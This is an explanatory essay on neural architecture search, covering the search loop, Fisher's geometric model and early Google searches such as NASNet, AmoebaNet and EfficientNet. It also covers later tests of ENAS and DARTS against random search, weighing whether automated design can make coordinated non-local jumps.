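# Neural architecture search as evidence on whether machines can make large design jumps

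## How automated design search works, and what would count as a large jump

Neural architecture search (NAS) uses a program to design neural networks, the trainable calculations behind most of today's artificial intelligence. The program proposes designs, scores them and keeps the best. Researchers were trying this by the late 1980s. White, Safari and colleagues (2022) write in *Neural Architecture Search* that it stayed a minor subject until a 2017 paper by Zoph and Le. They counted more than a thousand new papers in the two years before their survey. Related programs search for learning rules and for algorithms. Together they form the longest public record of machines redesigning machine-learning systems. This record is evidence on whether an automatic process can make a large, coordinated change to a complicated design, or can only adjust it a little at a time.

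### Architectures and the search loop

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". Each of its layers takes in numbers, combines them with other numbers called weights, and passes the result on. During training, a program runs many examples through the network and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The architecture, which training does not change, consists of the number of layers, their widths, the operation in each one and the connections between them. In image networks the most common operation is convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Pooling replaces each small patch with one number, such as its average. A skip connection carries a layer's input past other operations unchanged.

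Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2019), in *Neural Architecture Search*, split NAS into three parts: search space, search strategy and performance estimation.

The search space is the set of all designs that a search can propose, and people usually define it. Common spaces range from a few thousand designs to more than 10²⁰. Many cover only a cell, a small block of operations that the program searches for once and that is then stacked many times according to a fixed, human-written recipe. White and colleagues describe a trade-off between a small space full of hand-picked decisions, which makes a good design easy to find, and a large space of primitive parts, which takes longer to search but leaves room for something new. Elsken and colleagues had already warned that using existing knowledge about good networks shrinks the space but may also exclude building blocks that nobody has thought of.

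The search strategy is the rule that picks the next candidate. It may pick at random, or it may be evolutionary and copy good designs with small alterations. With reinforcement learning, a second program learns from the scores which choices to make. Gradient-based strategies blend all the options and gradually shift the blend toward the better ones. In recent work, a language model often proposes the candidates.

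Performance estimation is the scoring. The direct way is to train each candidate in full and test it on data held back from training, which costs so much that most searches take a shortcut. One shortcut is a proxy task: a smaller model, a smaller dataset or a shorter training run. Another is weight sharing, which scores many architectures with one jointly trained set of weights. As White and colleagues point out, weight sharing ties the strategy and the scoring so closely together that the three-part division no longer fits well. They also give the whole task as a formula. For a search space A, find the architecture a that minimises

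L_val(w\*(a), a), where w\*(a) is the set of weights w that minimises L_train(w, a).

L_train is the error on the training data, and L_val is the error on the held-back data. The formula has one optimisation inside another. Training finds the best weights for a given design, and the search compares designs by how well they do once trained.

A small search space makes it easy to follow one candidate through the whole process. *NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) defines cells with four nodes, each joined to every later one. That makes six connections, and each connection holds one of five operations, so there are 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. *A Comprehensive Survey on Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021) lists the operations as a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection and no operation. A candidate is a list of six entries. Suppose an evolutionary strategy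 proposes three 3×3 convolutions, one skip connection, one average pooling and one "no operation". The program builds the cell, stacks copies of it in a fixed outer frame, trains the network and tests it on held-back images. Say it gets 91% of them right. The strategy stores that figure, copies the list and changes one entry, perhaps replacing the pooling with a 1×1 convolution. There are 24 such neighbours (six entries, four alternatives each). If the altered cell scores 92%, it becomes a likely parent for the next round. When the budget runs out, the program returns the best cell it has tested.

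Dong and Yang trained every cell in this space and published the results, so a researcher testing a search strategy can look up each score in a table instead of training the network. An older table, NAS-Bench-101, gives results for each architecture after 4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs, or passes through the training data. The four-epoch score takes one twenty-seventh as much training as the 108-epoch score, but it is less reliable because a network that learns quickly at first can outrank one that would have ended up better.

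### Random sampling and random search

*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) defines two baselines with similar names. Random sampling returns one design drawn at random from the search space, so its expected score is the average over the whole space. Random search draws many designs at random, scores them all and returns the best.

Random sampling and random search can give very different results. If one design in a hundred is excellent, a single random sample has a 1% chance of being excellent, but a random search with 300 draws has about a 95% chance of including at least one excellent design (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Random search can therefore do well even when the designs in the space vary widely in quality. It selects the best design it has tried, but doesn't use past scores to decide where to look next. Strong results from random sampling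 are more damaging for a NAS method, because they mean that whoever wrote the space had already excluded most of the bad designs. Lindauer and Hutter recommended running both baselines, with random search given the same amount of time as the method under test, and complained that many papers ran neither. Researchers who did run them, mostly from 2019 onward, found them hard to beat.

### Local steps and non-local jumps

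A local step changes one or a few parts of a working design and helps without any further change, as the swap from pooling to a 1×1 convolution did. Most evolutionary NAS is built to work this way. Elsken and colleagues describe its mutations as local operations, such as adding or removing a layer, changing a layer's settings or adding a skip connection.

A non-local jump is either a change to several interdependent parts that helps only when they change together, or the introduction of a new design principle. A change can meet one condition without the other. The amount of code altered is a poor guide to whether a change qualifies. Doubling the width of every layer affects the whole network but adjusts only one setting. A new principle can be a tiny edit that helps immediately. The skip connection, for example, was a new principle when people introduced it to image networks, and it is little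 more than an addition operation.

The interdependent kind is harder for a search to find. Suppose a network scores 90% and three of its settings could change: how it rescales signals between layers, how large its initial weights are and how fast it learns. Each setting has 50 options, and one combination of three new values would raise the score to 94%. But changing just one setting to its correct value lowers the score to 88%, and changing any two gives 89%. A search that keeps only improvements will therefore reject each correct value when it tries it alone. It has to change all three together, and there are 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 combinations, so a blind search finds the right one once in 125,000 tries on average. At an hour per try, that is about 14 years on one machine. This estimate assumes that the three settings that matter are already known. If they could be any three out of twenty,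 there are 1,140 ways to choose them, and the odds fall to about one in 140 million.

*The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by the social scientist Herbert Simon, gives a contrasting example of a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time and needs only about 500 attempts. The three-setting example is worse than a safe without clicks, because each correct setting gives a discouraging signal.

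Biologists have studied how often real designs behave like the silent lock. They call the pattern reciprocal sign epistasis, meaning that two mutations each do harm alone but help together. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence and cites a theoretical result that a fitness landscape can have more than one peak only if it contains such a pair. Without one, a search that makes single changes and accepts only improvements will always reach the top. Measured landscapes lie between the silent lock and a landscape with a single peak. In one experiment on antibiotic resistance in the bacterium *E. coli*, five mutations could accumulate in 120 different orders, but because the mutations interacted, only 18 of those orders improved resistance at every step. Small NAS spaces may be even easier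 to climb. *Local search is state of the art for neural architecture search benchmarks* (2020) reports strong results from plain local search on such benchmarks, though its explanation is that the benchmarks may be too small or too simple to tell methods apart.

### Fisher's geometric model

Large blind changes have a second problem, which arises even without traps. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher described it in 1930 in a model of how organisms adapt.

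Picture a design as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each independent trait. One point in the space is the best possible design, and the current design lies at distance z from it. A random change moves the design a distance r in a random direction, and it helps if the new point is closer to the optimum than the old one. Call θ the angle between the direction of the change and the direction of the optimum. By the law of cosines the new squared distance is z² − 2zr cos θ + r², which is smaller than z² exactly when cos θ > r/2z. In two dimensions many random directions pass that test. In many dimensions nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the one that matters, so cos θ is almost always close to zero. More exactly, √n cos θ follows a standard bell curve, an approximation that *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021) found very good from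 about n = 10. The probability that the change helps is therefore about

1 − Φ(r√n / 2z),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

For a change half as long as the distance to the optimum (r/z = 0.5), this probability is about 21% at n = 10, 0.6% at n = 100, and less than one in a hundred trillion at n = 1,000. It falls much less for small changes. With r/z = 0.05, it is still about 40% at n = 100, and as r shrinks toward zero it approaches one half for any number of dimensions.

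Fisher concluded that adaptation proceeds by very many tiny changes. *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation* (Orr, 1999) recounts how later work corrected him. The geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out in 1983 that a tiny improvement, though likely to arise, is also likely to disappear by chance before it spreads, so medium-sized steps contribute most to adaptation. (In a roughly similar way, architecture search can easily miss a gain smaller than the noise between two training runs.) Orr then followed populations all the way to the optimum and found a few large steps among many small ones. Even with these corrections, the best step size shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and according to Nichol and colleagues the overall rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n. Orr named this the cost of complexity.

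The model assumes a single fixed optimum with fitness falling away smoothly around it, traits that contribute independently, and changes that go in uniformly random directions and each affect every trait. Network design violates all of these assumptions to some extent, and biology violates some of them. Jones (2010) reports on a study of yeast, worms and mice in which most mutations affected only a small fraction of traits. That weakens the penalty for complexity, as does any modular design in which changing one part leaves the rest alone. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* finds that if the optimum keeps moving, greater complexity goes with larger steps, which reverses the fixed-optimum prediction. In Fisher's landscape small steps are always enough eventually, so the model gives no reason to think a large jump is ever necessary. Any such reason has to come from cases like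 the three settings.

The assumption that matters most here is that the direction is random. In any number of dimensions, the half-distance step succeeds if it points within about 75 degrees of the optimum, which is a loose requirement. Random directions fail it in 100 dimensions only because about two-thirds of them lie within six degrees of a right angle. Large jumps in complex designs therefore require some knowledge of where to jump, but it can be rough. The same holds for the lock without clicks. If a theory of why networks train badly cuts each setting from 50 plausible options to five, the 125,000 combinations become 125. Simon named feedback along the way and previous experience with similar problems as two sources of such selectivity. The early NAS programs relied mainly on feedback, and what experience they had came from the people who wrote their search spaces. Training a language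 model on decades of research papers and code supplies a great deal of such experience, so results from the early searches may be a poor guide to later searches that use these models.

The record of neural architecture search also bears on how fast AI could improve AI. If machines can only redesign systems locally, a smaller share of the changes they try will help as AI systems gain more interacting parts, and complexity may slow improvement as it slows evolution in Fisher's model. Complexity would slow improvement less if machines could also make non-local jumps because they had some idea of which parts have to change together. People who disagree about how fast AI could improve AI often disagree about whether machines can make such jumps.

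### Four questions for each case

A claim that a machine has redesigned something can be impressive in several unrelated ways. Four questions separate them:

1. Did the search beat random draws from the same search space?
2. Was the central idea outside what people had supplied, whether in the search space, the starting design or the scoring?
3. Did the gain need coordinated changes, or would each change have helped by itself?
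4. Did the result hold at larger scale, and did practitioners adopt it?

A high benchmark score is not enough to answer any of these questions. The score depends on both the architecture and its training recipe, and the recipe often matters more. Lindauer and Hutter cite an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, in which better training methods, longer training and wider layers together added 3 percentage points of accuracy, while choosing the best architecture in the search space added less than 1. A random design trained with the same recipe might have scored as well, but someone would have to train one to find out. Finding out who thought of the decisive component requires comparing the winning design with the search space and the starting point. To test whether the changes depended on one another, someone has to add each change alone to the original design and measure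 the effect. A search also has to train hundreds or thousands of candidates, so it usually runs on networks small enough to make that practical, and a design that performs best at that size may lose its advantage in a network thousands of times larger.

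## The first large architecture searches, 2016 to 2019

Modern NAS began at Google Brain, a deep-learning research group at Google, which published four influential searches between November 2016 and May 2019. Quoc Le was an author of all four. The earliest searched over whole networks, while the later ones searched for a small piece or a small network, which people then assembled or enlarged.

### Zoph and Le's controller

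Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network to generate descriptions of others. This controller was a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information from each step to the next. At each step it assigned a probability to every option, and the program used those probabilities to draw one at random. For each convolutional layer, the program chose the height and width of the filters, which are grids of weights (1, 3, 5 or 7 for each dimension), the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64) and the earlier layers to connect to. Leaving aside the connections, each layer had 64 possible settings, so there were about 10²⁷ possible fifteen-layer networks.

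The program then built the network and trained it for 50 epochs on 45,000 of the small CIFAR-10 pictures. It measured accuracy on 5,000 others and cubed the highest figure from the last five epochs to get a reward. Cubing widens the gaps between high accuracies, so 90% and 94% become rewards of 0.73 and 0.83.

Ordinary training needs to know how a small change in each weight would change the score, and no formula gives that when the score comes from training and testing a separate network. Zoph and Le therefore used a policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning method that needs only the rewards. For a batch of m networks it shifts the controller's weights in the direction

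(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁ … aₜ₋₁) × (Rₖ − b),

where aₜ is the t-th choice in the description of network k, P is the probability that the controller gave to that choice, Rₖ is the network's reward and b is a moving average of earlier rewards. If a network does better than recent ones, every choice in its description becomes more likely. If it does worse, every choice becomes less likely. Since one score covers the whole description, a bad choice in a good network also gains probability, and such errors cancel out only over many networks.

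The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, later gave the search time as 28 days. That is 22,400 GPU-days, or about 61 years on a single GPU.

The CIFAR-10 result depended heavily on what Zoph and Le added by hand. Using only convolutions and skip connections, the search found a 15-layer network with 5.50% error. When the controller could also choose the stride, which is how far the filter moves between positions, the search space grew and the best network's error rose to 6.01%. In another version, the controller specified 13 layers, the program expanded each into a ready-made block of three, and pooling layers could go in at two set points. This lowered the error to 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which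 lowered it to 3.65%. The best human design at the time was DenseNet, which feeds each layer the outputs of many earlier ones. One version had an error of 3.74% and a newer one 3.46%. The search therefore roughly matched the best human designs, but only after the manual widening.

Zoph and Le called the 15-layer network a local optimum because altering it made its performance worse. Adding skip connections between all the layers raised the error slightly, to 5.56%, and removing every skip connection raised it to 7.97%. Two alterations are weak evidence for a local optimum, but the second shows how much the network depended on a component that people had put into the search space.

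Zoph and Le used the same method to search for a recurrent cell, the unit that updates a recurrent network's memory at each step. The task was to predict the next word in Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of English text. Researchers score this by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means as much uncertainty as a choice among 60 equally likely words. The controller filled in a tree of simple operations, which allowed about 6 × 10¹⁶ cells, and the search tried about 15,000 of them. The best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier design. Its first few steps resembled those of the LSTM, the standard human-designed cell from 1997, and Zoph and Le had also copied the LSTM's separate memory variable into the search space. They ran random search on this task too, and its best cell was worse.

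The lead over human designs lasted less than a year. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, used one automatic tool to tune the training settings of several cells. With 24 million weights each, a four-layer LSTM reached 58.3 on Penn Treebank, a one-layer LSTM 59.5, and a one-layer network with the searched cell 59.7, so the two cells were level at equal depth. On WikiText-2, a text collection about twice as large and not used in the search, the one-layer LSTM did clearly better, scoring 65.9 to the searched cell's 69.8. Melis and colleagues suspected that the searched cell had overfitted to Penn Treebank, but they wanted results from deeper versions before concluding so. They also found that tuning helped the LSTM much more than the searched cell, because Zoph and Le had already tuned theirs well, which means that much of the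 original lead came from tuning rather than from the cell.

### NASNet: searching for a cell

ImageNet, the main test for image classifiers, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Running the 2016 method on it directly would have taken far too much computation, so Zoph and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as a proxy task and searched for cells they could reuse in a larger network. They needed a normal cell, which keeps the height and width of its input, and a reduction cell, which halves them.

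Each cell had five blocks, and the controller made five choices per block. It picked two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and a way of combining the results (adding them or placing them side by side). An input could be the output of either of the two preceding cells or of an earlier block in the same cell. The controller chose from 13 operations, which Zoph and colleagues selected because they were common in the research literature. Specifying a design's two cells took 50 choices, and Liu, Zoph and colleagues (2017) put the size of the space at 10²⁸ designs in *Progressive Neural Architecture Search*.

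People fixed everything else, including the sequence of normal and reduction cells, the number of repeats, the initial number of filters and the order of steps inside each convolution. They also kept the common rule of doubling the number of filters whenever the image size halves. For the final training, they devised a technique that switches off random paths through the cell increasingly often as training goes on.

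The search trained 20,000 small networks for 20 epochs each, then trained the best 250 in full. It took 500 GPUs four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. After people enlarged the winning design, NASNet-A, it classified 82.7% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly. The best published human design had reached 81.5%. SENet, a human design still unpublished at the time, had also reached 82.7%, but NASNet-A needed 44% less computation. At a level of computation suited to phones, the lead was larger, 74.0% against 70.9%. These gains over the human designs of 2017 came from cells found on pictures only 32 pixels wide.

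After short training, the best network found by reinforcement learning was just over one percentage point more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the best found by random search. Zoph and colleagues noted that this gap was smaller than the one in the 2016 work, and took it as a sign that they had constructed the search space well. But Liu, Zoph and colleagues reported that the search never used five of the space's 13 operations and never concatenated results within a block. They dropped those options, searched from simple cells to complex ones, and matched NASNet's accuracy while training as few as one-fifth the number of networks.

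### AmoebaNet and the comparison of strategies

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, kept the NASNet space, with eight operations, and replaced the controller with evolution. The algorithm is short:

1. Train 100 random designs and put them in a queue.
2. Draw 25 of them at random and take the most accurate as the parent.
3. Copy the parent and make one change, either replacing one operation or reconnecting one input. (One copy in 20 stays unchanged.)
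4. Train the copy, add it to the queue and discard the oldest design, however good it is.
5. Go back to step 2 until 20,000 networks have been through training, then return the most accurate of them all.

Earlier versions of this kind of evolution discarded the worst design, not the oldest. Real and colleagues suspected that this gave lucky networks too much influence. Training is noisy, so a mediocre design sometimes gets a high score, and if it stays in the population it can produce many descendants. With ageing, which discards the oldest design, a design survives only through its copies, and each copy has to train well too. In a toy problem whose only difficulty was noise, ageing did better as the number of dimensions grew.

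Their comparison of strategies was the most careful of the period. Evolution, reinforcement learning and random search used the same search space and training code, with five runs each. Every run trained 20,000 networks, which took 450 GPUs about seven days. Evolution and reinforcement learning ended at about the same accuracy, although evolution improved faster at the start and found networks that needed less computation. Both beat random search. Elsken and colleagues put the gap at about two percentage points for the small networks used during the search. After people enlarged the best networks by their standard recipe and trained them fully, the gap shrank to about half a point, with roughly 4% error for random search and 3.5% for the other two.

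The best evolved design, AmoebaNet-A, tied with NASNet-A on ImageNet, reaching 82.8% at about the same size. Real and colleagues then widened it as far as memory allowed. At 469 million weights it set a record of 83.9%, and the extra 1.1 points came entirely from size. They finished another variant, AmoebaNet-D, by hand, applying three more mutations of the kinds that were still helping late in a run and adjusting the training settings. AmoebaNet-D won a Stanford competition for training to a set accuracy at the lowest cost, $49.30.

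### EfficientNet: a searched network and a human scaling rule

*EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) introduced the most widely used networks of the period. Tan and Le used a search to design a small network, EfficientNet-B0, then scaled it up into seven larger ones, B1 to B7, using a rule they devised themselves.

The search reused the space of MnasNet, an earlier search for phone-sized networks. It scored each candidate by

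accuracy × (F/T)^−0.07,

where F is the number of arithmetic operations per picture and T is a target of 400 million. Doubling F multiplies the score by 0.95, so a network twice as costly has to be about 5% more accurate, in relative terms, to come out ahead. The main building block was the inverted bottleneck, which people had designed for an earlier phone network, MobileNetV2. Tan and Le added squeeze-and-excitation, a human-designed component from SENet that strengthens or weakens each feature according to the picture as a whole. B0 scored 77.1% on ImageNet with 0.39 billion operations. ResNet-50, the standard human-designed network, scored 76.0% with 4.1 billion.

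An engineer with more computing power can make a network deeper, make it wider or give it higher-resolution pictures. Most people had scaled only one of these. Tan and Le scaled all three together, multiplying depth by 1.2^φ, width by 1.1^φ and resolution by 1.15^φ, where φ sets the overall size. Doubling the depth doubles the computation, but doubling the width or the resolution quadruples it, so raising φ by one multiplies the computation by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² ≈ 1.9. B7, the largest of these networks, scored 84.3%, the same as an earlier, enlarged AmoebaNet with more than eight times as many weights.

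Tan and Le tested the scaling rule on the searched network and on human-designed ones. The table shows ImageNet accuracy before scaling and after scaling in different ways to roughly four times the computation.

| Base network | Unscaled | Deeper only | Wider only | Sharper pictures only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 (searched) | 77.3% | 79.0% | 78.9% | 79.1% | 81.1% |
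| MobileNetV2 (human) | 72.0% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 74.8% | 77.4% |
| ResNet-50 (human) | 76.0% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |

With similar compute, the human rule beat the best single-dimension scaling by 2 accuracy points on the searched network and by 0.6 to 0.7 on the two human-designed networks. The rule's exact constants mattered little, since *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling* (2021) got nearly the same accuracy by scaling the three dimensions uniformly, without tuning a factor for each.

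The search's own contribution is harder to isolate. The enlarged MobileNetV2 scores 77.4% with 1.3 billion operations, while EfficientNet-B2 scores 80.1% with 1.0 billion. The 2.7-point gap also reflects squeeze-and-excitation and the training settings, which Tan and Le customised for EfficientNet and name as one source of its gains. They did not report a random search in the same space, which would have helped to separate these effects.

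### What became of these networks

EfficientNet-B4 matched the accuracy of two earlier searched designs, NASNet-A and AmoebaNet-A, with about a fifth as many weights. *Automated Deep Learning* (2021) reports another complaint about NASNet-style cells, that they run slowly because they send data along too many parallel paths.

Better training then helped older human designs to catch up. In *ResNet strikes back* (2021), Wightman, Touvron and Jégou trained the unchanged 2015 ResNet-50 with modern methods and reached 80.4% accuracy. The ResNet-50 that Tan and Le had compared with EfficientNet-B0 scored 76.0%. *Revisiting ResNets* (2021) combined better training, minor design changes and a new scaling scheme, and the resulting ResNets ran 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast as EfficientNets of the same accuracy on Google's own chips. Tan and Le had set up their search to save arithmetic operations rather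 than time because they had no particular chip in mind, but the number of operations turned out to be a poor guide to speed.

A larger change came from outside NAS in 2020, when researchers adapted the transformer, a human-designed architecture for language, to images. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention, an operation that computes each patch's new values from all the patches. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) write in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* that these models quickly displaced convolutional networks as the best image classifiers. The 13 operations in the NASNet space did not include attention, so no search in that space could have found a vision transformer.

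Liu, Mao and colleagues rebuilt ResNet-50 by hand, copying features from a transformer called Swin and retraining after each change. A modern training recipe alone raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%, and the redesign raised it to 82.0%. After pretraining on 14 million pictures, their largest version scored 87.8%. EfficientNetV2-XL, a network found by architecture search, scored 87.3% with about half the computation. When trained only on ImageNet's own training pictures, a searched network scored 85.7% against 85.5% for the hand-designed one, and it ran faster. Searched convolutional networks therefore remained competitive in 2022, but people had supplied the field's new principle.

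A search that keeps only improvements would have missed one of these manual steps. When Liu, Mao and colleagues moved the shrinking of the image into separate layers, training broke down. They then added normalisation layers, which rescale the signals, wherever the resolution changed. Training recovered, and accuracy rose from 81.5% to 82.0%. Swin already had both parts, so they did not have to find this combination blindly.

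### The four questions

These searches beat random search in the three papers that tested it, by a point or two on small networks. The Google teams ran those tests on their own methods, and independent audits began only in 2019. The tests also don't show how good an average design in the search space is, though Liu, Zoph and colleagues give a hint. The 136 distinct one-block cells in their space, the simplest it allowed, averaged about 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after only 20 epochs.

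The searches found new ways to arrange parts inside the cells, but people had supplied the parts and all the central ideas. Real and colleagues looked for general lessons in their evolved cells and noticed that unusually many branches led into each cell's output. Their tests confirmed that this raises accuracy, as the human designers of the ResNeXt network had already found. Scaling depth, width and resolution together was closer to a new principle, but the idea came from Tan and Le rather than from a search.

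The best evidence on coordinated changes is that evolution and reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy in the same search space. The reinforcement learning controller draws a complete design each time, so it can change any number of parts at once, while AmoebaNet's evolution changes one. This suggests that single changes were enough to find cells as good as any the controller found. Evolution can also pass through slightly worse designs, because a copy slightly worse than its parent can still be the best in a later draw of 25. None of the four papers reports a direct test, which would add the parts of a winning cell to a simpler one, one at a time. EfficientNet's three dimensions interact, but each also helps by itself, so a program making single changes would not get stuck there either.

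The image designs worked well at larger scale, unlike the recurrent cell, which had already fallen behind on a second text collection. NASNet-A and AmoebaNet-A stayed accurate when moved from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, and AmoebaNet-A kept improving as it was enlarged to 469 million weights. EfficientNet has stayed in use the longest, mainly as a small network. *Google is all you need* (2025), a paper on a lightweight classifier, still includes EfficientNet among the networks it describes.

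## Tests against random search, 2019 onward

Google's first searches took thousands of GPU-days each, so hardly anyone outside the company could repeat them. In 2018 two new methods, ENAS and DARTS, cut this to a few GPU-days or less. Researchers elsewhere could now run the same search many times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) and compare the results with random designs from the same space. Three groups did so in 2019 and found that the random designs did nearly as well, partly because the search spaces were narrow and partly because of the shortcut that let the new methods use so much less computation.

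### ENAS: one set of weights for every candidate

The earlier searches trained each candidate at length, recorded one score and threw the weights away. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, reused the weights. Their method, ENAS, treats the search space as one large network that contains every possible operation at every position. Each candidate is a part of that network with the rest switched off. If position 4 can hold a 3×3 convolution, a 5×5 convolution or pooling, then all candidates with the 3×3 convolution there share one set of weights for it. Training one candidate therefore also changes many others.

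The program alternates between two phases. In the first, it goes through the training pictures in small batches, draws candidates from a controller like Zoph and Le's, and adjusts only the weights those candidates use. In the second, it freezes the weights and trains the controller by policy gradient. The reward is the candidate's accuracy on a small batch of held-back pictures, using the shared weights, so scoring a candidate takes one quick calculation. At the end, the program draws several candidates and retrains the best-scoring one from scratch.

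Searching for a pair of cells this way took 11.5 hours on one GPU. The resulting network had 2.89% error on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.65% for NASNet-A. To check that the search mattered, Pham and colleagues trained one random design from each space. The random pair of cells had 6.77% error, compared with 3.54% for the searched pair under the same training, which was simpler than the training used for the 2.89% result. On Penn Treebank, the random recurrent cell had a perplexity of 81.2, compared with 55.8 for the searched one. Each comparison used only one random design, which is very weak evidence about the whole space.

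*Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) lists two weaknesses of weight sharing. Training is not guaranteed to converge, and no design can reach its best performance, because it shares its weights with all the others. The second weakness harms the search mainly when it lowers some designs' scores more than others and so changes their ranking.

### DARTS: a choice turned into a mixture

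Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, did without a controller. Gradient descent, the method that trains a network's weights, needs quantities that it can change slightly, and a choice between pooling and convolution offers nothing in between. DARTS (Differentiable Architecture Search) therefore runs all the candidate operations on every connection and adds up their outputs in adjustable proportions. Each operation o on a connection has a number α_o, and its share of the mixture is

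p_o = exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α_o′),

where the sum runs over all the operations on that connection. For an input x, the connection's output is Σ p_o · o(x). With three operations whose α values are all zero, each has a share of one third. If training raises the convolution's α to 1, its share becomes 58% and the others fall to 21% each.

The best weights depend on the architecture, and training them to completion after every change in α would take far too long, so DARTS estimates their response from one trial step. It repeats two moves:

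1. Change α slightly in the direction that lowers L_val(w − ξ∇L_train(w, α), α). The first argument is the current weights w after one trial training step of size ξ.
2. Change w slightly in the direction that lowers L_train(w, α).

The program uses half of the CIFAR-10 training images to adjust the architecture parameters, α, and the other half to adjust the network weights, w. When Liu, Simonyan and Yang adjusted both on all the images together, the resulting cells were worse than those from their random baseline. After 50 passes through the data, the program keeps the two strongest incoming operations at each node, deletes the rest and trains the remaining network from scratch.

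DARTS searches through a long series of small local steps. Each step changes the shares on every connection at once, but the gradient measures the effect of changing each share slightly while the others stay fixed, so the changes are not coordinated. In the earlier example of three settings that help only together, the gradient would point away from all three correct values.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang ran four DARTS searches, each taking a day on one GPU, and picked the best cell. Its average error on CIFAR-10 was 2.76%, close to the AmoebaNet results that had taken 3,150 GPU-days. The best of 24 random designs had an error of 3.29%. On Penn Treebank, the best of eight random designs had a perplexity of 59.4, against 55.7 for DARTS. They described random search as competitive and said this reflected the importance of search space design.

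### Giving random search the same shortcuts

Long training runs had used up the budget for the 24 random designs, while DARTS benefited from weight sharing. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) made the comparison more even. They tested two improved forms of random search on the DARTS search spaces, with nearly the same final training and about the same computing time.

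One random search used early stopping. It trained random designs for one epoch, gave the best quarter about four times as much training, and repeated the selection up to a limit of 300 epochs per design. This let it try more than 700 designs on CIFAR-10 in nine GPU-days and more than 300 on Penn Treebank in two.

The other version used weight sharing. For each batch of training data, the program picked a random design and updated the shared weights that the design used. It then scored thousands of random designs with those weights and kept the best. Li and Talwalkar did this four times, retrained the four winners and chose among them. This version lacked only a strategy that learns from past scores, so comparing it with methods that have one shows how much the strategy adds.

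| Search | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline from the DARTS paper | 3.29% | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| ENAS, in the DARTS team's tests | 2.91% | 58.6 |
| DARTS, rerun | 2.78% | 55.9 |

The results for random search with weight sharing were somewhat lucky. A second run on Penn Treebank gave a perplexity of 56.5, worse than DARTS, and six runs on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.92% error, about 0.14 points behind DARTS. In the original DARTS paper the gap on CIFAR-10 was 0.53 points, so about three-quarters of it disappeared when random search also used weight sharing. Li and Talwalkar also tried several settings for their random search and kept the best, which helped it somewhat. On Penn Treebank, a human-designed LSTM with a more elaborate output layer beat every searched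 cell, with a perplexity of 54.4.

Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers on new NAS methods, published at three leading conferences since 2018, and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Short training runs could also give misleading rankings. When Li and Talwalkar retrained the cells from four DARTS searches, the one that ranked first after 100 epochs ranked last after 600.

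### Single random designs and scrambled rankings

In *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) compared NAS with random sampling, which should be much easier to beat than random search. They ran ENAS, DARTS and NAO ten times each. NAO trains a model to predict accuracy and then adjusts designs to raise the prediction. They also drew ten designs at random and trained them the same way, without choosing among them.

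On Penn Treebank, the average perplexity on held-out text was 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS, 62.0 for NAO and 60.1 for the random designs. The best single cell, at 57.6, was a random one. On CIFAR-10, the searched designs averaged between 96.6% and 96.9% accuracy, and the random ones about 96.5%. Yu and colleagues concluded that the search methods were no better than random sampling. That is a little too strong for images, where ENAS and NAO differed significantly from random sampling in the paper's statistical tests, though the gain was less than half a percentage point.

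Either the search spaces contained no design much better than average, or they did and the methods failed to find it. To tell which, Yu and colleagues built a space of only 32 recurrent cells and trained each cell ten times, so that they knew the quality of every design. None of the three methods found the best cell in any of its ten runs. DARTS never found one of the top five, and ENAS returned the same cell every time.

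They then tested whether weight sharing was to blame by ranking designs twice, once with shared weights and once after separate training. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged −0.004 for the 32 recurrent cells, so shared weights gave no information about which cell was better. For image cells, it fell from 0.441 in the smallest search space to 0.195 in the largest, where shared weights put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance.

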